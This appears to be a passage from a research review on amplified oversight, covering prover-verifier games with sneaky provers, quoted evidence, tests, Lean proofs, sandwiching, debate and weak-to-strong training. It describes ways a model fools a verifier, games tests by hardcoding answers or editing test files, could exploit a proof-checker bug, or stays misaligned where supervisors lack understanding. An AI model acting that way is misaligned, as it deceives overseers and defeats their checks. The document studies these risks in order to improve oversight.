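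In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and earned its reward only by convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions. This is weak evidence because it comes from the same pilot study, but it fits the idea that a verifier can become more robust without solutions becoming clearer to people.

### How small the verifier should be

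The verifier in the main human test used about a thousandth as much computing power in pre-training as the prover. Training went much the same way with verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth as much.

With a verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable. In one solution from this run, the model repeatedly wrote that it would "define some useful concepts", then gave a father's age in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the model was accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Some of the evidence that the solutions were hard to follow again comes from the flawed pilot study.

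Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check even a clear solution, so the prover can learn nothing useful from its scores. When the prover and verifier are alike, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. A strong verifier might also follow steps that a person can't, which would give the prover less reason to write them out.

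These explanations are guesses. The researchers tuned an important setting, the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's data, only for the verifier at one thousandth, so the failures at other sizes might disappear with better tuning.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Within 8,000 training steps, none of them learned to fool a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's computing power after that verifier's first round of training. Provers trained with two of the three rewards could still fool a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's computing power until the last of its five rounds. Developers may therefore have to choose between a larger verifier that is harder to deceive and a smaller one that requires simpler explanations.

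### The need for known answers

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that in prover-verifier games, both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on ground truth. This is awkward for amplified oversight, which is meant for work that people can't reliably mark. Developers who already know the answer to a problem don't need a legible solution to it.

Developers could train a model on mathematics and code problems with known answers, then use it on questions without them, in the hope that it still writes clearly. Kirchner and colleagues expected training on diverse subjects to help legibility transfer, but they used only one set of fairly easy, standardised problems and didn't test for transfer. The method also needs subjects in which words can justify a conclusion. The researchers give face recognition as an example of a bad fit, because people recognise faces easily but can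 hardly explain how.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues proposed that the legibility tax could be avoided by using two models, one to solve the problem in whatever way works best and another to turn its working into a clear solution. They also favored this split because pressure on a model's working to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They first train a solver to give correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions. In its "faithful" role, it has to make the solution convincing and keep the solver's final answer, but its reasoning may be quite different from the solver's. In its "sneaky" role, it receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

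The change requires a new definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right about every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is right:

completeness: for every x, if c(x, h(x)) = 1 then v(x, h(x)) = 1

This allows a system to make mistakes and still be checkable, which suits oversight better because a reviewer wants to know which answers to reject. Kim and Lee prove a theorem like the earlier one, but in theirs equilibrium requires the translator to preserve the solver's answers as well as be complete and sound.

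The researchers also change how they calculate the reward. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the researchers subtract the mean from the verifier's scores, then divide by the scores' spread.

- A version with the wrong kind of final answer for its role loses 2.
- A version with the right kind of answer but a below-average score also loses 2.
- In the sneaky role, any other version earns its scaled score.
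- In the faithful role, any other version earns its scaled score if the solver was right, and loses that amount if the solver was wrong.

A faithful translation with a scaled score of 1.3 therefore receives a reward of 1.3 if the answer is correct and −1.3 if it is incorrect. This discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes look very convincing. But it doesn't encourage the translator to expose them, because a translation that the verifier scores as less convincing than average receives −2. For a wrong answer, the translator gets the highest reward by being only slightly more convincing than average.

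On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3%. Taken at face value, these results show that the translator removes the loss of accuracy that comes from making solutions easier to check.

The first comparison is less impressive than it looks because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could hardly lose much accuracy. The 22.3% is also a doubtful baseline. Kim and Lee changed the training method in several ways to speed it up, and stopped after four rounds. They acknowledge that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. The tax is about 35 points in their version, compared with about 20 in the original.

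Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They found that the translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, but their example suggests that shortening can remove a necessary step. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. The translator's early version kept both steps. Its eighth-round version left out the addition, going straight from 126 to "Answer: 168". The sneaky version from the same round had almost the same steps and gave 126 as its answer. A reader who didn't notice the missing step might well prefer the wrong solution, because its answer follows from the last line of working.

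The example shows what can go wrong when a translator has the answer in advance and only needs to satisfy a verifier, but one example can't show how often this happens. The models were also small and old (Llama-2-7b as solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B as verifier), and stronger ones might leave out fewer steps.

### Rewarding reasoning that another model can use

Other researchers have tried simpler rewards that don't involve a sneaky role. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning is enough to determine an answer. They deleted the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. If GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

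They trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Sufficiency fell on 17 of them and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a puzzle about rearranging a table of numbers, for example, the model gave more correct answers while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. This seems to have happened because the model didn't need the reasoning. On the puzzles where its reasoning was least informative, a copy that learned to answer directly did about as well. A reward for the final answer can improve the written steps only if the answer depends on them. This kind of training therefore risks the loss of legibility that Kirchner and colleagues saw, but doesn't always cause it.

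Adding a reward for sufficiency made the reasoning more informative at about the same accuracy. The model could have earned this reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained after the researchers removed such passages. The researchers also tried showing the model a few dozen clear explanations by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Neither remedy noticeably reduced accuracy. But the sufficiency test is lenient, since reasoning can pass it with important steps missing, and the reader was stronger than the writer, whereas oversight needs weaker readers to be able to check stronger writers.

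In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's solution at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and asked a smaller, weaker model to finish it. The larger model earned an extra reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. The effect on the larger model's accuracy depended on which model they trained. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a Qwen model's accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary training, at 77.0% compared with 76.2%. A Llama model's accuracy fell to 45.0% from 50.0%, although it improved when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers.

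But the smaller model in this method cooperates with the larger one and never has to reject a solution. Anil and colleagues found that a verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim once the prover became adversarial. Lee and colleagues did not test misleading solutions or ask people to judge any. Their reward may make correct solutions easier to continue without making wrong ones easier to spot.

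In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of correct solutions by 12 existing open models, and measured how often the small models could finish them. Solutions from more accurate models tended to help the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a capable model can be legible to weaker ones.

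They then asked small models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. On hard mathematics problems, these judges scored 0.80 on Kimi's solutions but only 0.47 on those of GPT-OSS-120B, on a scale that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. On graduate-level science questions, the link between the two measures disappeared after the researchers controlled for solution length. The researchers suggest that a small model can check an arithmetic step but not a chemical fact it has never learned. If so, clear writing would help a weak checker only when the solution includes everything needed for the check that the checker has not already learned.

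Roytburg and colleagues also tested three reward models of the kind developers use in training. The scores these models gave to correct solutions had almost no relation to how useful the solutions were to a weaker model. Relying on these reward models would therefore do little to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

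## Answers that come with quotations, tests or formal proofs

A clear solution doesn't help a reviewer much if they lack the facts needed to judge it. The model can partly make up for this by attaching evidence that a person or program can check separately, such as a quotation, a set of tests or a formal proof. The reviewer then needs to know less about the subject and to trust the model less. But the evidence usually establishes less than the answer claims, so someone still has to judge whether it is enough.

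### Training models to quote their sources

A rater may need hours to research whether a paragraph on the history of swear words is accurate, but only a minute to check whether a quoted passage supports it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) relied on this difference to train one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to answer questions with references. The model used a text-only web browser to search, follow links, scroll and save extracts from pages, then wrote an answer based on the extracts.

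The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. Raters then compared pairs of its answers, each shown with its references, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by the people it had imitated.

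In this system, the model quoted a source by giving the browser a command. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a DeepMind model, GopherCite, to write the answer and the quotation as one piece of text. While GopherCite wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that matched a passage in one of the retrieved documents, so the model could not invent a quotation. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

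On short factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with about 84% of answers and passages that people had chosen. On questions that asked for an explanation, they found 67% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions where its reward score was lowest, the results rose to 90% for short factual questions and 80% for explanations. Each test used only about 120 questions.

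### How a genuine quotation can mislead

A claim can be false even when software confirms that its supporting quotation is genuine and a reader confirms that the quotation matches the claim. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative.

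The format contributed to this mistake because GopherCite had to quote something, and hardly anyone has written a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Menick and colleagues give another example, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. The claim is true, but a reader would need a list of every president's occupations to confirm it.

Selective quotation is harder to notice. A model can quote a study accurately but leave out several failed attempts to repeat it. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation, so a qualification in the document's next sentence could not lower the score. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training gave the model an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not represent the evidence fairly. They expected this problem to get worse as models improved. Both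 they and the GopherCite team suggested a form of debate, in which a second model searches for quotations against the claim.

### Cited help with court files

More recent evidence on cited answers comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. When they don't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court staff then have about four minutes to check whether the company's filing, which averages 55 pages, meets more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment.

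The researchers built an assistant that works through the requirements one at a time.

1. It retrieves the pages most likely to matter.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A program looks for each of these in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
4. The model uses what remains to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the passages.

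Earlier studies cited by Worledge and colleagues found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they choose the evidence before writing the answer. But checking the quotations did not make the recommendations reliable, as the assistant was still wrong in 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the requirement.

To test whether it helped people, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and any requirement they had not reached by then counted as satisfied. Three people examined each case independently, and their majority vote determined the correct answers. The analysis used 204 reviews from each group.

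With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds per requirement. The gains varied between requirements.

| Accuracy (%) | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
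| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Whether the request matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

On the remaining two requirements, students were right at least 95% of the time even without help. The assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact, which fits the idea that confirming a fact is easier than finding it. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

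Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound filings. The evidence that they caught more bad ones is weaker. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group concerned a case with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, and students rejected eight of these without the assistant and nine with it. They improved more at catching requests for more money than the complaint allowed, from 11 of 18 without the assistant to 17 of 18 with it.

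The study also cannot show how much the quotations contributed, because no group received recommendations without them. Jain and colleagues separated the two kinds of help by giving some fact-checkers evidence without a verdict. Conditions in the experiment were easier than in the court. The students had more than twice as much time per case, and both groups worked from an explicit checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court's own staff.

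### What passing tests show

When the answer is a program, the model can attach tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If the expected output is right, a failed test shows the reviewer an input the program handles incorrectly, while a passed test shows only that the program handles that particular input correctly.

How well passed tests predict a program's behavior on other inputs depends on how the developer chose the tests. Suppose a bug affects a share p of the inputs a program receives in use, and a developer draws n test inputs at random from the same population. The chance that every test misses the bug is (1 − p)^n. With 300 tests, this is about 5% for a bug that affects one input in 100, but 97% for a bug that affects one in 10,000. Random tests are therefore unlikely to expose the bug that drops a customer record when two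 have the same timestamp, if such pairs are rare. A developer who thought to test equal timestamps would find it with one test.

If the same model writes a program and its tests, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly treats any two customer records with the same timestamp as duplicates, the expected output in its test will be one record instead of two, and the faulty program will pass. The test could still help a reviewer, who may find it easier to question an example in which two customers become one than the relevant line of code.

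A model can also pass tests without doing the task. If it has the 20 inputs that developers will test with, it can write a program that returns a stored answer for each. If it can edit the test files, it can delete a failing test or change the expected output. Reinforcement learning that rewards only passed tests gives these tricks the same reward as a correct program.

Developers can make these tricks harder by keeping the test files out of the model's reach and using new inputs for each run. A stored list of answers will then fail, but a program that handles only the kinds of input that tests usually contain may still pass. To estimate what their tests miss, developers can plant bugs in a working program and count how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 40 of 50, they probably catch about 80% of similar bugs, though perhaps not 80% of the bugs that models produce.

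### What Lean checks

A formal proof can cover every possible input at once. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check each step against fixed rules. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to read the proof. DeepSeek's verifier, by contrast, checks proofs written in ordinary language and can overlook an error.

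This matters more now that AI systems write proofs too long for anyone to read. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Groups describe symmetry (the 24 rotations of a cube form one), and the theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading them at one line a second, day and night, would take a person about 16 months.

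The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for the theorem and uses a different one.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let through a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026. Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, and Lean now comes with four extra ones (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming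 that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own checking code, but not in the software that compiles and runs it.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians used this checker in November 2026, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the kernel to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to.

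### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one its author meant, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

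That mistake does little harm, because Lean will reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one into a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version required the two primes' sum minus the target to be zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formal version for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers accepted the proof. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 gave the right sum only for 6. The experiment shows that adding more checkers won't catch such mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they happen by accident.

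The formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with such code, Xena counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

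For short statements, an expert can usually spot a mismatch by reading. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library written by AI. These include the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. In mid-November, the blog post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

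The fact that Lean accepted the proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. But if a definition wrongly included extra groups, the theorem would become easier to prove. People still have to read the definitions to rule this out. They have 5,600 lines to read, about one for every 7,700 in the proof, and a few experts could do that.

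A correct formal statement with an accepted proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the argument in the accompanying paper is sound. The AI system that translated the argument may have replaced a faulty step with a different one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. It also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This worst-case result gives little indication of how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. The difference between the written and formal proofs matters to someone who plans to reuse a step from the written argument, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

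### Proofs about programs

A proof about a program can also show something different from what the developer meant. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that the program merging customer records always produces a list sorted by time, containing only records from the two original lists. A program that drops a record, or even returns an empty list, satisfies this specification. The developer also has to require that every original record appears in the output. A reviewer can check these three conditions much faster than 900 lines of code, but has to notice if one is missing.

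The proof may also be about a simplified model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how an engineer at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of the company's software, mostly in Lean. A few short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. If the model leaves out the way two processes can interfere with each other, a proof about the model doesn't cover that interference in the running program. They think that as proofs become easier to write, choosing the right specification and model is increasingly the hard part.

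### Knowing that a proof is correct and understanding it

Someone who trusts Lean can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks a mathematician knows that a result is true only after studying it and becoming personally convinced. Mathematicians relied on authority before Lean, too, since few can have read all 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups. But people wrote that proof, so somebody had understood each part of it, whereas it is possible that nobody has understood a proof written by an AI.

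STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions at the conference. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk.

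The paper must still contain every proof, but reviewers may reject it for a poor talk alone. The conference thus checks an author's understanding separately from the correctness of the result. A recorded talk is an imperfect check, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system had prepared, and nobody can interrupt with a question. STOC's organisers describe the new rules as experiments.

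## Weaker and stronger models as stand-ins for people and future systems

The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands, but most work has no such checker, so people have to decide whether to accept it. To test whether AI help improves those decisions, researchers need to know the right answers, and nobody knows them for work beyond every expert. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this difficulty follows from the definition of amplified oversight, which is meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Even after training, an overseer who thinks a system is misbehaving may not know which of them is mistaken.

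Researchers therefore create an artificial verification gap on tasks whose answers they know, and hope the results carry over to systems stronger than people. They use four main designs.

| Design | Who supervises | Who is supervised | Where the gap comes from | Who holds the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-experts | A model that knows more than they do | Knowledge or time | Experts, or an answer key |
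| Hidden information | A judge who can't read a text | Debaters who can | Access to the text | An answer key |
| Weak labels | A small model | A larger model | Ability | An answer key |
| Weak critics | A small model | A larger model | Ability | An answer key, which also selects the critiques |

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching, which places a model between people with less knowledge of a subject and experts with more. Its example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on far more text about illness than most people who give health advice on Reddit have read, but tended to answer like a random internet user. In sandwiching, the less knowledgeable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision, and the experts only grade the result.

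A commenter on the proposal replied that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve may rely on a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. The commenter expected the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert.

Bowman and colleagues first tried a simplified version of the design in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, while the model had the full text. The model, a long-outdated one from Anthropic, often made mistakes.

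| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model alone, with its best method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with model | 75 | 77 |
| Vote among four people with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They found that they could mostly trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and that it helped to ask about each answer option in a separate conversation. However, on the exam questions where the group voted with the most confidence, its answers were right only 81% of the time.

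These averages come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out two others who did much better alone than the rest of their group (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) and outperformed the model. The experiment was meant for supervisors who know less than the model, but leaving these two out also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but nobody could give the overseers of a superhuman system this feedback.

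Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern. People who answered the exam questions correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

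Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. A model gets 60% right, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person follows this strategy, copying the model only on the questions they don't know, the pair scores 76% (40 + 0.6 × 60). This is close to the real result, even though the person has not evaluated any of the model's answers. If a better model gets 90% right, including everything the person knows, the pair also scores 90%, and the person catches none of the model's errors.

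The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably talk longer about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong. The pattern was also absent from the story questions, where participants had no earlier knowledge. They asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. The improvement on the stories is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's claims, at least when they can look up the facts.

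### Hiding the text from the judge

The time limit on the stories created a gap without any experts. Debate researchers widened it by not letting the judge read the story at all. Two debaters who can read it argue for opposite answers, only one of which is right. They support their arguments with short quotations that software has matched to the text. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which the judge questions one expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultancy represents a worst case of RLHF, where the rater depends on a model that may be trying to mislead them.

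*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, and also tried GPT-4 in that role. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the later GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used a second prompt to pick the most persuasive one. A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

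| Judge's accuracy (%) | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judge (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 experts, human judge (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, human judge (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, model judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself. When judges chose wrongly in the human consultancies, the most common problem was that a dishonest consultant had withheld the decisive passage, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

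Khan and colleagues also tested how the experts' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. The judge became less accurate as a single consultant became more persuasive, but more accurate as two debaters did, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more. This supports the hope that training models to win debates would make them more truthful, although the researchers selected persuasive arguments instead of training the debaters. The result also depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

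Hiding a text from the judge makes debate's job fairly easy, because the debaters only have to pass on facts that the judge can already reason about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore used nine sets of questions, only three of which had a hidden article. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

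When there was a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than without help, but all of them did best when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5's improvement was just statistically significant, Gemini 1.0 Pro's was not, and Gemma 7B did worse with debate. Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments, like the smallest verifier in prover-verifier training. Still, the success of debate on hidden stories did not carry over well to gaps in ability.

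Kenton and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate when they let the model choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without an article. A lone consultant convinced the judges about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. When an opponent argued back, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. The experiment tested only models prompted to debate, whereas the theory of debate applies to models trained to win.

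### Weak labels for strong models

Sandwiching and debate aim to improve the supervisor's judgement, whereas research on weak-to-strong generalisation takes poor judgements as given. In the design introduced by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model stands in for people and a larger one for a future system. The small model labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and researchers train the larger model on these labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on the true answers to find out what it could have achieved. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

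performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak model)

Suppose the small model judges 60% of programs correctly, and the larger one judges 90% correctly after training on true answers. If the larger model reaches 78% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered (78 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 60% of the gap, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means it does no better than the small model, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would after training on true answers.

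A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. The student may treat the teacher's random mistakes as noise. But if the teacher always approves programs that drop a record when two share a timestamp, the student can learn that rule as easily as any other. The performance gap recovered is an average, so it can be high even when the student has learned a systematic mistake like this one.

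A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the method's limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also finds that a strong model trained for too long starts to copy its teacher's errors, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher's labels, even though it must disagree with some of them to improve on the teacher.

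*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of a more worrying failure. In 2025 work by Yang and colleagues, strong models satisfied the weak supervisor on requests it understood but remained misaligned on others. The test score would not reveal this if most of the questions came from areas the supervisor understood.

### Weak critics for strong models

Jin and colleagues give the weak model an easier job. It doesn't have to label or judge an answer, only to suggest a useful direction for revising it, such as checking a boundary case or a missing condition. Their training method, critique distillation, repeats these steps:

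1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.
5. They train the strong model to behave without the critique as it would with it.

In the last step, the researchers take an answer the strong model has already written and compare the probabilities it gives each successive word with and without the critique. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and train the model to reduce it, with the aim that the model will no longer need the critic.

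Before training anything, Jin and colleagues tested whether critiques from a weaker model improved a strong model's answers. The weaker models were about a quarter of the size of the strong ones.

| Success rate (%) | One attempt: strong model alone | One attempt: revised after weak critique | Best of 16: strong model alone | Best of 16: revised after weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
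| Following detailed instructions | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

In the "best of 16" columns, a question counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right. An overseer without the answer key would not know which answer to pick, so the results for one attempt matter more. On mathematics, the gain for one attempt is two problems out of 60. The critic in that test solved only 40% of the problems itself, so a model may be able to help with problems it often can't solve.

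However, some of the improvement probably comes from having a second try. The researchers compared revised answers with unrevised ones, but not with answers the strong model revised without a critique. In one test, they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused it for all 16 attempts. On the instruction-following task, the model still succeeded at least once on 88.0% of requests, about ten percentage points more than with no revision.

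Training raised average accuracy on instruction-following from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a test of 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The final figure, only about one point above the start, is the fairer estimate because picking the best point in training requires an answer key.

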